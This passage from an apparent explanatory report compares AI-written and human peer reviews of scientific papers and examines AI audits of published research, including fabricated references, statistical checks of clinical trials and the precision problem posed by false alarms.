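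The scientists judged GPT-5.2's review to be at least as good overall as the best human review 48.6 percent of the time, compared with 32.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 and 30.3 percent for Gemini 3.0 Pro.

The models might have made more good criticisms if the limit had been higher. In a later test, Kim and colleagues raised it from 5 to 15 criticisms per paper for the newer GPT-5.4. The model then made an average of 7.4 criticisms per paper instead of 3.6, and the share that passed all three tests rose from 94 to 95 percent. An AI judge rated these criticisms, so the percentages aren't comparable with the scientists' ratings. The judge agreed with the scientists about as often as the scientists agreed with each other.

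Unlike most of the other comparisons, this one does not appear to have been blind. The scientists answered questions about "AI reviewers", and the models' criticisms had a distinctive format of a claim followed by quotations. Scientists who distrust AI may have rated these criticisms lower, and others may have been impressed by their thoroughness. The format also gave the models an advantage on evidence, because nobody had asked the human reviewers to quote anything.

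A second scientist rated 27 of the papers independently. The two scientists agreed on whether a criticism was correct 86 percent of the time, but on its significance only 60 percent of the time. The models' advantage over the best human reviewers comes mostly from the significance ratings, on which experts agree least.

### How much the reviewers overlap

Two human reviewers of the same paper mostly raise different points. Kim and colleagues had an AI judge compare each criticism with those in the paper's other reviews, and it found 26 percent of one person's criticisms in another person's review. A single AI model raised 27 percent of a person's criticisms, about the same overlap as between two people.

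The AI reviews overlapped with each other much more than the human reviews did. When the judge compared one criticism from each of two AI reviews, they matched 21 percent of the time, versus 3 percent for two human reviews. This sevenfold gap is partly due to length, because each shared criticism makes up a larger fraction of the possible pairs when reviews are short. If two people each make eight criticisms and have two in common, they share a quarter of their criticisms, but only 2 of the 64 possible pairs match, or 3 percent. If two AI models each make four criticisms and share one, they also share a quarter, but 1 of 16 pairs matches, or 6 percent. To reach 21 percent, the models would have to share about three of the four. The overlap between models is therefore still much larger than between people, but closer to three times as large than to seven.

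An editor who replaced three human reviewers with three AI models would lose many specific criticisms. Together, the models commented on the same part of the paper for 83 percent of the human criticisms, but made the same criticism only 46 percent of the time. For example, two reviewers can object to the same figure, one because it has no error bars and the other because colour-blind readers can't make it out.

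About 26 percent of the models' criticisms matched nothing in any human review of the paper. The scientists judged 82 percent of these correct, almost the same rate as for the models' other criticisms, though a somewhat smaller share were highly significant. Adding a model to a panel of human reviewers would therefore yield roughly one new criticism per paper, usually a correct one.

### What the scientists disliked and liked

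The scientists also commented on the AI reviews. Kim and colleagues sorted 260 complaints into 16 types of weakness. The most common, with 54 complaints, was ignorance of a field's norms. For example, GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing enough detail for outsiders to reproduce its analysis. The scientist who rated this criticism replied that the laboratory, CERN, keeps such material internal and that nobody expects authors to release it with a paper.

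Another 46 complaints concerned demands that were too harsh or beyond the scope of the paper. In 37 cases, a model's review listed something as missing that was in the paper. Claude Opus 4.5 criticized a study of future air pollution in China for not correcting a known bias in its climate models, although its methods section described the correction and gave the equation. Kim and colleagues attribute such mistakes to the amount of material. When a model has read more than it can hold at once, it continues from a summary, which may leave out the relevant passage.

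This is the reverse of the most common mistake on the CONSORT checklist, where models tended to mark missing items as present. The instructions may explain the difference, because a checklist leads a model to match a passage to each item, whereas a request for criticism leads it to produce objections.

The scientists most often praised the models for checking statistics and methods (45 comments) and for reading the authors' computer code (28). One model found that the equations in a physics paper did not clearly match the code. The scientist who rated that criticism was impressed and admitted to rarely checking code because it takes so long. Models have an advantage here because they can check code without tiring. However, most reports of clinical trials come without code, so a medical journal would benefit less from this kind of checking.

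### Harvard's comparison with paid reviewers

King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, chose stronger human reviews for comparison, from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that gives university researchers comments on a draft before they submit it to a journal. Experts in the field choose each reviewer from another university, and the service pays reviewers well and may hire them again if they do well. It asks them to read the whole paper, write at least one and a half to two pages, and focus on helping the author revise. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88 percent rated their review as high or very high quality. Former journal editors told King and Worthington that the reviews were among the best they had seen.

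The experiment covered 124 manuscripts and 134 human reviews from 2019 to 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each manuscript under two conditions. In one, it had the same instructions as the human reviewers and no tools. In the other, it had a specially written prompt and searched the web about 12 times per review.

The main judge was another AI model, GPT-5.5. King and Worthington chose a model from a different company because AI judges sometimes favour text from their own model family. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) describes how GPT-5.5 compared the two reviews of each paper overall and in up to seven areas, such as methods, weaknesses and communication, and gave each review marks from 0 to 10. It made every comparison twice, with the reviews in opposite orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times, so a tendency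 to favour whichever review came first could not decide the winner.

GPT-5.5 chose the AI review in 132 of the 134 pairs, and in the other two its choice changed with the order of the reviews, according to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026). One of the paper's figures seems to show 134 wins, but the difference is trivial. King and Worthington report that the AI review also led in all seven areas, with win rates between 87 and 100 percent.

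Three former editors of leading journals each compared 10 pairs of reviews without knowing who had written them, and they chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements. This is the most important result of the experiment, because a preference among AI judges for AI-written text can't explain it. The sample is small, however, and Dolan's account suggests that all three editors read the same 10 pairs, in which case the 30 judgements cover only about 10 manuscripts.

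King and Worthington also checked the statements in the reviews against the manuscripts, counting a statement as wrong if the manuscript contained evidence against it. They judged the statement wrong in 57 of 1,039 assessments for the AI reviews (5.5 percent) and 152 of 956 for the human reviews (15.9 percent). The AI reviews they checked came from the model without web access.

Kim and colleagues found the opposite when they compared AI models with the best human reviewers. Between 14 and 18 percent of the models' criticisms were incorrect, compared with 8 percent of the best human's and 21 percent of the worst human's. The rapidPeer reviewers' 15.9 percent falls between those two figures, so the two studies differ mainly in their AI error rates.

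Claude Opus 4.8 is newer than the models Kim and colleagues tested, and it had to keep track of only one manuscript instead of a folder of files. But the two teams also defined errors differently. The complaint about the CERN paper was based on a misunderstanding of the customs of particle physics. A scientist in the field could recognize that mistake, but checking the complaint against the manuscript would not reveal it. The 5.5 percent therefore probably underestimates how often a specialist would disagree with the AI reviews. The human figure is probably also too low, but perhaps by less, since human reviewers usually know their field's customs.

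### Criticism of the Harvard experiment

The sociologist Hendrik Erz raised several objections in a blog post, *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review* (2026), five days after the first version of the paper appeared. He says that almost all of the manuscripts were quantitative, that an AI model had drawn up the areas for comparing the reviews, and that the former editors were probably not experts in the papers' subjects. He also finds a success rate of nearly 100 percent suspicious in itself.

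The high win rate shows how consistently the judge preferred the AI reviews, not how much better they were. If every AI review were slightly more thorough than its human counterpart, a judge that rewards thoroughness would choose the AI review every time. The editors' 87 percent is probably a better guide to how often a human reader would prefer the AI review.

The objection about the areas matters only for the separate results on methods, communication and so on, because GPT-5.5 and the editors also ranked the two reviews overall. The lack of qualitative papers limits what the experiment can show about sociology or history, but it is not much of a problem for medicine, where most trials are quantitative. A bigger problem for medical journals is that the papers came mostly from the social sciences. King and Worthington say that extending their results to other fields would take more evidence.

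The editors' lack of subject knowledge is the most serious of Erz's points. They had not read the manuscripts either, according to EconoTimes. They could tell whether a review was clear, specific and constructive, but often could not have known whether a criticism was wrong or ignored the customs of the field. The scientists in Kim's study complained most about those two faults. GPT-5.5 still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of the 134 pairs when it had the full manuscript, but it may miss the same customs that Claude does.

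Erz nevertheless thinks that King and Worthington handled research ethics carefully and were open about their limitations. He also uses AI models to check his own papers before colleagues see them. He disagrees more deeply with the implication that people could stop reviewing.

Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, is more favourable, though he dislikes the word "dominate" in the paper's title. He points out that the AI reviews kept their lead when the comparison included only reviews of similar length, and when the team had the human reviews rewritten in the style of an AI model, so length and polish can't fully explain the result. His main reservation is that RapidPeer's reviewers help authors improve a draft, whereas a journal's reviewers also help an editor decide whether to publish it. Turner thinks an accountable person should make that decision.

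The experiment also didn't test whether the AI reviews led to better papers. An author might like a long list of suggestions but ignore most of them.

### Comparisons at medical journals

Medical journals have produced smaller comparisons, with mixed results. *AI as a peer reviewer* (Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues, 2026) compared 77 human reviews with 41 AI reviews of 40 manuscripts from a cardiology journal, which had accepted half of them and rejected the other half. The AI reviews were generated with Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini in "deep research" mode, in which a model searches for and reads sources before it answers.

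The investigators took unusual care to hide which reviews AI had written. Two of them rewrote all 118 reviews by hand in the same format, removing the headings, numbered lists and stock openings that give AI writing away. Two experienced editors then scored each review from 0 to 2 on each of seven qualities.

| Quality | AI reviews | Human reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the manuscript | 1.88 | 1.69 |
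| Focus on the core content | 1.93 | 1.68 |
| Balance between strengths and weaknesses | 1.88 | 1.42 |
| Suggestions for improvement | 1.93 | 1.69 |
| Specific and accurate criticism | 1.90 | 1.44 |
| Politeness | 1.76 | 1.66 |
| Clear recommendation | 1.93 | 1.78 |
| Total out of 14 | 13.2 | 11.4 |

Zancanaro and colleagues say that the AI reviews scored significantly higher on five of the seven qualities, but the difference in understanding also meets their threshold, which makes six. The scale is too coarse to show much more, because the AI reviews got nearly full marks on almost everything and the editors had no room to distinguish a good AI review from an excellent one.

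The team mainly asked how often a reviewer's recommendation matched the journal's final decision. The AI reviews matched it for 27 of 40 manuscripts (67.5 percent). The human reviewers' majority recommendation matched it for 23 of 32 (71.9 percent), excluding eight manuscripts on which they were tied. The difference could easily be due to chance. The human reviewers also had an advantage because the editors would normally have read their reviews before deciding, whereas the AI reviews had no influence on the decisions.

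Neither group was good at spotting the rejected papers. The models recommended rejecting 12 of the 20, and a majority of the human reviewers recommended rejecting 9 of 16. But a journal's decision is a poor test of whether a paper is sound. All 40 papers were eventually published, including the 20 this journal rejected.

Rajakumar, Sankaran and Ashok compared human and ChatGPT reviews of 119 *BMJ Open* articles in the *Postgraduate Medical Journal*, and their findings were less favourable to AI. According to King and Worthington, the human reviewers raised more detailed and more varied points of substance. Rajakumar and colleagues conclude that AI can screen manuscripts for basic errors but lacks insight, critical judgement and an awareness of context. The lack of context awareness resembles the main complaint of the scientists who rated the *Nature* papers.

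At the BMJ, Alahdab and colleagues have reported early results from five submissions. Five older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, and two people reviewed each submission. An experienced editor rated all 35 reviews with the Review Quality Instrument, which has eight questions scored from 1 to 5. Nick Black and Fiona Godlee, two of the instrument's three creators, also worked on the BMJ's planted-error experiments.

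The AI reviews scored an average of 4.1 for identifying strengths and weaknesses, compared with 2.7 for the human reviews. They also scored higher on constructiveness (4.0 to 3.0) and on comments about the writing, tables and figures (3.7 to 1.8). These averages come from one editor and five manuscripts, so they could change a lot. The team plans to cover 200 submissions to four BMJ journals, add a second editor and ask the authors what they thought of the reviews.

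*Evaluation of Large Language Models for Peer Review in Transplantation Research* (Shen, *JMIR AI*) tested how well five open models could guess the rank of the journal in which each of 200 papers had appeared. It did not compare reviews written by AI and by people, though it is sometimes grouped with studies that did. The journals were divided into four equal groups by prestige. The best result was 35 percent correct, compared with 25 percent expected from random guessing.

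Another 43 percent of the guesses counted as near misses, for a combined 78 percent. If a near miss means a neighbouring group, a model could have scored 75 percent by answering "second group" every time. The study is good evidence that these models couldn't guess a journal's prestige from a paper, but it doesn't show much about whether they could review one. More usefully, it found that adding a prestigious or an obscure university to a paper made no statistically significant difference to the models' guesses.

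### Why the comparisons disagree

The comparisons of written reviews used different models and measured different things.

| Comparison | AI models | Measure | Which did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | GPT-5.2 (best of three) | Share of criticisms that were correct, highly significant and well supported | AI |
| Kim and colleagues | GPT-5.2 (best of three) | Overall quality, against the best human review | About even |
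| King and Worthington | Claude Opus 4.8 | Choice between two reviews | AI |
| Zancanaro and colleagues | Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini | Seven qualities, scored 0–2 | AI |
| Alahdab and colleagues | Five older models | Eight questions, scored 1–5 | AI on at least three questions |
| Rajakumar and colleagues | ChatGPT | Detail and variety of points | Human reviewers |

Newer models probably explain part of the difference. *Current capabilities of large language models as peer reviewers* tested ChatGPT 4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, both now well out of date, on ophthalmology manuscripts. Their comments lacked enough detail and support from the literature and avoided firm recommendations, and the study concluded that journals should not use AI in reviewing. In the cardiology study, by contrast, 41 percent of the models' reviews recommended rejection, and none recommended anything milder than major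 revision.

The age of the model can't be the whole explanation, though, because GPT-4o also did well in the BMJ's early results. The instructions matter too. RapidPeer's guidelines call for a comprehensive and constructive review, so a model that follows them closely will produce what the judges were looking for. Kim's models could make only five criticisms, which would have disadvantaged them in a comparison like Rajakumar's that rewards variety.

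The choice of raters may matter just as much. The AI reviews did better with the editors and GPT-5.5 than with the scientists who knew the subject. Editors who rate reviews from many fields tend to notice whether a review is clear, balanced and useful, while specialists notice whether it is correct.

Finally, which reviewer comes out ahead can depend on the measure. When scientists in Kim's study read one set of reviews, GPT-5.2 had a higher share of good criticisms than the best human reviewers, but fewer good criticisms in total. Reviewers who write a lot have an advantage on the total, while leaving out weaker points raises the share.

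### Why the preferred review may miss the errors

None of these scales measures how many of a paper's errors a review misses. Suppose a trial assigned patients to treatments by the day of the week. One two-page review summarises the trial accurately, praises its strengths and makes eight sensible suggestions about the tables and the discussion, but doesn't mention the allocation. Another has three blunt sentences explaining that the allocation was not random and the comparison is therefore unreliable. The second review would score higher against a list of the paper's known errors. On the cardiology editors' scale, however, the first could get full marks, and the second would lose points for balance, suggestions and perhaps politeness.

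Greenhalgh's review for the BMJ, which stopped after three fatal flaws, would also have scored low on a scale that rewards suggestions for improvement.

A reader who compares two reviews without the manuscript also can't notice an error that both missed. Rating each criticism separately has the same limitation, because it measures precision but not the share of the paper's errors that were found. GPT-5.2 could make five correct and important criticisms of a paper and still miss the flaw that invalidates it.

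In *SciReview*, the model that found the most planted errors did not get the experts' highest ratings for its reviews, perhaps because it also raised more false alarms.

Kim and colleagues come closest to a detection rate for whole reviews by counting how many of the best human criticisms the AI models also made. A single model made 36 percent of them, and the three models together made 59 percent. The 96 percent that Claude Opus 5.5 achieved on planted errors is much higher, but it measures a different ability. Most criticisms in an ordinary review are requests for another experiment, a comparison with earlier work or a more cautious conclusion, rather than reports of clear-cut errors, and two competent reviewers may reasonably make different requests.

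The BMJ's training trial recorded the number of errors caught and editors' quality ratings for each of hundreds of human reviews. Comparing the two scores would show how well editors' ratings predict the number of errors caught in human reviews. Repeating the comparison with AI reviews of the same three manuscripts would show whether fluent writing makes the ratings less reliable.

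## Audits of published papers and the problem of false alarms

There is no answer key for the errors in published papers, so someone has to check each error an AI model reports. Checking false alarms wastes work, and the rarer real errors are, the more false alarms there are for each real error found.

### Why rare errors make precision fall

Suppose 100 of 1,000 published trials have a given serious error, such as biased randomisation. Suppose also that an AI model catches 96 percent of these errors, which is Claude Opus 5.5's rate on planted errors, and wrongly flags 10 percent of the sound papers. The model then flags 96 papers correctly and 90 by mistake, so its precision, the share of flagged papers that have the error, is 52 percent (96 of 186).

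If only 20 of the 1,000 papers have the error, the same model correctly flags about 19 papers and wrongly flags 98. Its precision falls to 16 percent, so an editor has to check about six flagged papers to find one with the error.

If *p* is the share of papers with the error, *d* the detection rate and *f* the share of sound papers that the model wrongly flags, then:

precision = *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

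| Sound papers wrongly flagged | Precision if 100 of 1,000 papers have the error | Precision if 20 of 1,000 papers have the error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 52% | 16% |
| 1% | 91% | 66% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 95% |

When errors are rare, reducing false alarms improves precision much more than catching the last few errors. With 20 faulty papers and a 10 percent false-alarm rate, raising the detection rate from 96 to 100 percent would increase precision only from 16 to 17 percent. A model that caught 60 percent of the errors but wrongly flagged only 1 percent of sound papers would have a precision of 55 percent.

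These figures are for one type of error. If a model checks for 14 types and has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm on each, independently of the others, it will wrongly flag about 13 percent of sound papers. With a 10 percent chance on each, it will wrongly flag about 77 percent.

Without false-alarm rates, nobody can use Rust's experiment to predict the precision of an audit. Even a precision figure from that experiment would be too optimistic for an audit, because every manuscript in it was full of errors.

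### Invented references in biomedical papers

The largest audit in medicine looked for references to articles that don't exist. *Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin and Gupta, 2026), a letter in *The Lancet*, examined 2,471,758 papers dated January 2023 to February 2026 from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles. The papers contained 125.6 million references, and the team checked the 97.1 million that had an identifier from PubMed, the main index of medical literature.

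Their software compared each reference with the PubMed record for its identifier, flagged mismatches, and removed those caused by garbled text. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small and now old Anthropic model, then screened the remaining mismatches to separate references that were likely invented from those with harmless differences in wording. For example, one paper cited "Depression and anxiety in young adults with ID". The real article has a much longer title that spells out "intellectual disabilities", so the reference was probably careless rather than invented.

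Finally, the team searched for the remaining references in PubMed, two other large databases and Google Scholar. They counted a reference as an error if the article turned up under a different identifier, and as fabricated if it turned up nowhere. They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers.

Three independent reviewers checked 500 entries without seeing the system's verdicts, and the team calculated a precision of 91 percent. The reviewers agreed with each other fairly well (kappa 0.71). If the same precision applies to the final list, about 3,680 of the 4,046 references were invented and about 360 were false alarms.

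That is a very low number of false alarms for such a rare error. Only about one in 24,000 references was on the final list. A system that wrongly flagged one sound reference in 1,000 would have produced about 97,000 false alarms, far more than the number of real cases. Topaz told 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that false alarms were the project's hardest technical problem.

The layers of checking probably mattered more than the AI model. Claude 3.5 Haiku only narrowed the list, and database searches showed whether an article existed. Most methodological errors can't be checked this way, because no database records details such as whether a nurse could see the next treatment assignment.

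Topaz and colleagues did not measure their detection rate. They excluded the 23 percent of references without a PubMed identifier, which were mostly to websites, books and reports. Some of these were probably invented, since an invented article has no identifier of its own, and the true number of invented references may be considerably higher than the number they found.

In 2023, about one paper in 2,828 contained at least one fabricated reference. The rate rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 by early 2026. A steady 9 percent of false alarms could not explain this tenfold rise. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), the sharpest increase came in mid-2024, as AI writing tools spread. The timing fits, because papers written with tools that became popular in 2023 would have been published about then.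 But the team also names paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent or poor manuscripts, and changes in which journals the archive includes as possible causes.

A fabricated reference doesn't show that a paper's results are wrong. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports that 246 of the affected papers had three or more fabricated references, which leaves 2,564 with only one or two. In one 2025 surgical paper, 18 of the 30 references that the team could check were fabricated. Each matched the paper's narrow subject and was credited to real urologists. The rate of fabricated references was 57 percent higher in review articles than in other papers. This is worrying because treatment guidelines rely on reviews, although Topaz said that the team had not traced any effect on patients.

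Audits of references can also differ in what they count. GPTZero, a company that makes software for detecting AI-written text, scanned papers from NeurIPS, a large AI conference, and an employee checked every flagged reference by hand. According to Fortune (2026), the software also flags real papers cited with invented co-authors or altered titles. Topaz and colleagues would not count a real paper cited with invented co-authors as a fabrication, so the two audits' rates are not comparable.

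### Audit Clinical Evidence

Audit Clinical Evidence (ACE) checks the results of published clinical trials, apparently without using AI models like GPT or Claude. *Detecting errors, fabrication, and misconduct in clinical trials*, by ACE's founders (Jané and Mvududu, 2026), describes statistical tests, searches of trial registrations and related papers, and ImageTwin, a program that looks for duplicated or altered images. ACE is a useful example of how to report errors so that other people can verify them.

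One of its tests, GRIM, checks whether a reported average is arithmetically possible. If 15 patients each get a whole-number score on a depression questionnaire, their total must also be a whole number. The average could therefore be 12.40 (186/15) or 12.47 (187/15), but not 12.43. A related test, GRIMMER, does the same for standard deviations.

An impossible average can be a typing error, or a false alarm if some patients skipped the questionnaire and the auditor divided by the wrong number. ACE guarded against such false alarms by testing every possible sample size, according to *How Do We Deal With Seriously Problematic Research?* (Health Nerd, 2026), a newsletter that independently examined the first audit.

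That audit covered three 2019 papers on exercise for depression in patients with heart failure. The papers appear to report overlapping groups from one trial, with identical baseline figures, yet they give three different ethics approval numbers and don't cite each other. Seven of the nine pairs of means and standard deviations for the main outcome failed GRIM or GRIMMER. The reported benefit was about three standard deviations, while Health Nerd puts Ozempic's effect on body weight at about one.

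The second audit found a simpler mistake in a small trial of resistance training for depression. The tables labelled standard errors as standard deviations. A standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of patients. With 16 patients in a group and a standard deviation of 6 points, the standard error is 1.5. If the treatment lowers the depression score by 3 points, the effect is 3/6, or 0.5 standard deviations. Anyone who mistakes the 1.5 for the standard deviation will calculate an effect of 3/1.5, or 2.0, which is four times the correct figure.

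Most researchers who pooled this trial with others did something similar. Jané and Mvududu found 24 meta-analyses (studies that combine the results of several trials) that reported an effect for this trial, and 19 of them overstated it.

Across the two audits, ACE reports 139 "research integrity violations" in these four papers. That total includes minor issues as well as serious ones, so it sounds worse than it should. The papers' reach is more important. ACE counts 26 clinical guidelines, 94 systematic reviews and 514 articles that had cited them. A citation doesn't prove that a guideline's advice depended on the trial. But guideline authors may also rely on a flawed trial they haven't read, because they use reviews that include it. Health Nerd traced the three exercise papers into systematic reviews, and those reviews into 22 guideline documents.

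ACE's choice of papers also keeps false alarms down. Its first audit was of trials with implausibly large effects, and it prioritizes specific concerns that readers send in. This raises *p* in the formula above, so a given test has higher precision than it would on trials picked at random. A journal could use an AI model the same way, starting with trials whose results already look odd.

### AI papers, mathematics and astrophysics

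Outside medicine, AI models have done more of the auditing themselves. In August 2026, Nature's *AI agents are checking the scientific literature* reported that these systems were proving good at finding faults in decades-old papers and in reference databases. The share of reported faults that are real varies a lot between audits, and so does how carefully people have checked them.

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to check 2,500 papers from two AI conferences and a journal. They looked only for errors with a clear right answer, such as a wrong formula or a table that contradicts the text. One copy of the model listed possible errors, and a second rechecked them and removed those it classified as false alarms. This left an average of 4.66 errors per paper.

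The team then checked by hand all 316 errors reported in 60 of the papers and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2 percent. The checkers were the study's own authors, who would want their system to work, but many of these errors leave little room for opinion. In one paper, the text gave 500 steps for a procedure and a table gave 1,000. In another, a checker constructed a counterexample showing that a theorem was false.

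Many of the false alarms came from converting PDF files to text. In one case the software dropped a square root sign, so the AI model reported the formula as wrong. People could usually recognise these conversion problems quickly from the model's explanation. The model also objected when a paper used the letter Z for something that most papers call *p*, even though the paper defined it.

To measure the detection rate, the team planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers, and the system found 60 percent of them. This allows a rough estimate of the true number of errors. If 83.2 percent of the 4.66 errors reported per paper are real, the system found about 3.9 real errors per paper, and if it found 60 percent of all errors, each paper has about 6.5. The estimate is uncertain because planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, and because the 60 papers all had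 at least one error that the system considered substantive.

Most of the 263 confirmed errors were minor. The human checkers judged 86 to be substantive, meaning they could change a result or mislead a reader. The system judged 76 to be substantive, including 62 of the 86 that the checkers had picked. Bianchi and colleagues advise caution about the exact counts, since the human checkers also disagreed among themselves.

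News coverage can easily omit these distinctions. The headline of 程 (2026), *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题*, says that 99.2 percent of papers in top journals have problems. The system did flag something in 99.2 percent of the papers in the study, but the study covered only AI papers, and nobody had confirmed the errors in most of them.

The same article describes another kind of audit, in which a US company's AI agents tried to reproduce the results of 168 papers selected for talks at the 2026 ICML conference. Ninety-two had at least five claims that the agents could test. In 34 of these papers, the agents reproduced more than 40 percent of the claims, and in only eight did they reproduce at least 80 percent. Sometimes they found a real discrepancy, as with a paper that described a method that trained 0.77 percent of a model's parameters when the released version had trained 6.31 percent. Other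 failures came from missing files or incompatible software, and 程 points out that failing to reproduce a result is very different from fraud.

In mathematics, an AI model can sometimes prove that an error it reports is real by giving a counterexample. For example, the number 9 disproves the claim that all odd numbers above 1 are prime. A team at MathArena, a project that tests AI models on mathematics, asked GPT-6.1 Sol to extract the main theorems from papers posted online and look for counterexamples. Counterexamples to research theorems are much harder to find, but a specialist can often check one without working through the whole proof.

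Tim Gehrunger, a member of the team, reports the results in *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He writes that the counterexamples were verified and sorted by severity, but he doesn't say whether people or AI models did this.

| Worst problem in the paper | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample found | 35.7% | 60.6% |
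| Clear intention, but not literally true as written | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Minor error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| Major error in a central claim | 5.9% | 1.5% |

Sixty-four percent of the earlier papers contained a false theorem, but in a large share of these the author had only forgotten to exclude a trivial case, such as zero. Major errors affected about 39 of the 656 papers.

The later rate of major errors rests on just two papers, so its exact value means little, but minor errors fell too. Gehrunger thinks some authors had already run an AI check and corrected what it found. He also suggests that the AI may have missed errors in the recent papers, because more of them are partly AI-generated and an AI model may have trouble finding errors in an AI-generated argument.

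In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (2026), the mathematician Alonso Castillo-Ramirez used AI to check a few dozen papers in his own areas. It flagged mistakes in five, and he confirmed all five. Five flags are too few to establish high precision, because a model whose flags were right only 55 percent of the time would still get five out of five about once in 20 attempts.

The astrophysics audit of November 2026 involved a far bigger claim and much less checking. A widely shared post on X claimed that Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in published papers. The computer scientist Greg Durrett examined the claim with a colleague, and *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) concludes that many of the supposed errors were mistakes by the model.

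The 872 major errors came from a detailed check of only 659 papers, the 200 most cited and 459 others. The 50,000 papers mentioned in the post were the wider screening, which checked 50,269 papers for problems such as plagiarism, retractions and leftover chatbot text, and found very little. The detailed check found an average of 1.3 major errors per paper, a rate that should have made the auditors suspicious of their definition of "major".

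Durrett's colleague Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist at the University of Virginia, looked at a few of the claims about papers he knew. The first concerned a 2015 simulation of how the amount of heavy elements in galaxies relates to their mass. According to the AI model, the simulation agreed with observations only because the paper mixed different ways of calibrating the measurements. Torrey thought the paper's claim of agreement was perhaps generous but supported by the evidence, so he did not consider it an error. He also found the model's proposed correction barely readable and said it relied too heavily on a single calibration, which astrophysicists generally avoid.

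Torrey's objection doesn't show how many of the 872 claims are wrong, because he chose only a few papers, all ones he was familiar with. Experts could check a random sample of 100 claims to estimate the precision, meaning the share of claims that are correct, to within about ten percentage points. The people who announced the total could have arranged this check beforehand.

| Audit | Papers | Errors reported | Share confirmed | Who checked |
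|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topaz and colleagues | 2,471,758 | 4,046 fabricated references | 91%, from a check of 500 entries | Three independent reviewers |
| ACE | 4 | 139 violations, some minor | No figure | Its founders, who publish their calculations |
| Bianchi and colleagues | 2,500 | About 11,650 | 83% of 316 | The study's authors |
| MathArena | 793 | Major errors in about 41 papers | No figure | Not stated |
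| Castillo-Ramirez | A few dozen | 5 | 5 of 5 | Castillo-Ramirez |
| Astrophysics post | 659 in detail | 872 "major" errors | No figure | Torrey examined a few and rejected at least one |

The audits that measured precision looked mostly for errors that a person can verify with a database, a calculation or a counterexample. The astrophysics audit also included matters of professional judgement, such as how closely a simulation has to match the data. Methodological errors in trials include both kinds, since a reader can see whether a paper reports ethics approval, but whether its conclusions go too far is often debatable. None of these audits measured how often a current AI model is right when it flags a methodological error in a published trial.

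### Who pays for the checking

Finding possible errors has become cheap. Bianchi and colleagues' system checked 2,500 papers for less than $0.50 each, or under $1,250 in total. Having specialists confirm the reported errors would cost far more. The scientists in Kim's study took an average of about nine and a half minutes to rate each criticism. At that pace, checking all 11,650 reported errors in the AI papers would take one specialist about 1,850 hours, roughly a year of full-time work. Checking the 872 astrophysics claims would take about 140 hours.

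This is one reason researchers usually check only a sample or, like Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, only one model's reports. A sample is enough to estimate how common errors are, but it doesn't identify which of the remaining reports are false, so anyone who wants to correct particular papers still has to check those reports one by one.

Someone who publishes a list of claimed errors can leave the checking to others. In the astrophysics case, Torrey and Durrett did the checking, though they had no part in the audit. Durrett remarks that an effort to use AI to fix human errors ended up using people's time to fix the AI's errors. ACE and Bianchi and colleagues did much more of the checking themselves, which is slower and limits how many papers they can cover.

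After someone confirms an error, a journal still has to act on it. Topaz told 林 that 98.4 percent of the papers with fabricated references had been neither corrected nor retracted when his team checked. He thinks correcting old papers will be the hardest part, because it is expensive and no organisation wants to be responsible for it. Health Nerd has posted about 100 comments on PubPeer, a site where readers discuss published papers. Many of them describe very serious problems, but fewer than one in ten of the comments has led a journal to act.

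An editor who already ignores most well-founded complaints has even less reason to read new ones if half of them are false alarms. People who send AI-generated reports to journals would therefore do more good by checking the suspected errors and sending a short list than by sending a long, unchecked one.

### Wrongly accused authors

A mistaken entry in an audit does little harm if the audit only estimates a rate. If 360 of the fabricated references reported in *The Lancet* are real, the total is about 10 percent too high and the upward trend remains. If somebody used the same list to accuse researchers of inventing sources, the accusation could be false for up to 360 papers.

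An author whose paper is on a public list of "major errors" has to spend time on a rebuttal or leave the accusation unanswered. Readers outside the field may not be able to tell who is right, and may never see the rebuttal. None of these audits measured what happens to such authors, so it is unclear how often a false accusation damages a career or a paper's reputation. SciReview disqualifies a whole run for a single false alarm, which would be a sensible standard for public accusations against named people.

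Even a correct report can lead to an unfair accusation. Topaz started his project after an AI tool he was using to polish a commentary added an invented reference. He missed it when he checked the references, but the journal's editor noticed it. If the reference had been published, an auditor would have been right to report that the source didn't exist, but wrong to infer that Topaz had made it up.

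Auditors can reduce the risk in several ways. Bianchi and colleagues paraphrased the passages they used as examples and left out the papers' titles. ACE names the papers and publishes its reports while the journals are still considering them. But it also publishes its code and its correspondence with the editors, which gives authors a specific calculation to answer.

Authors can also check their own work with AI, and Gehrunger recommends doing this before posting a manuscript and for older papers. They can often dismiss a false alarm in minutes because they know what they meant and did, and the false alarm stays private. Castillo-Ramirez checked his 2023 paper this way. He had long doubted a calculation in its last section, and ChatGPT 5.6 Sol correctly identified the proof of Theorem 17 as wrong.

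## What happens when journals and conferences use AI reviewers

In most comparisons of whole reviews, the AI models' reviews weren't used to make decisions about papers. Two large computer science conferences, however, have used AI in live peer review. Computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences that review full papers, much as journals do.

### An AI assistant for 20,000 reviews

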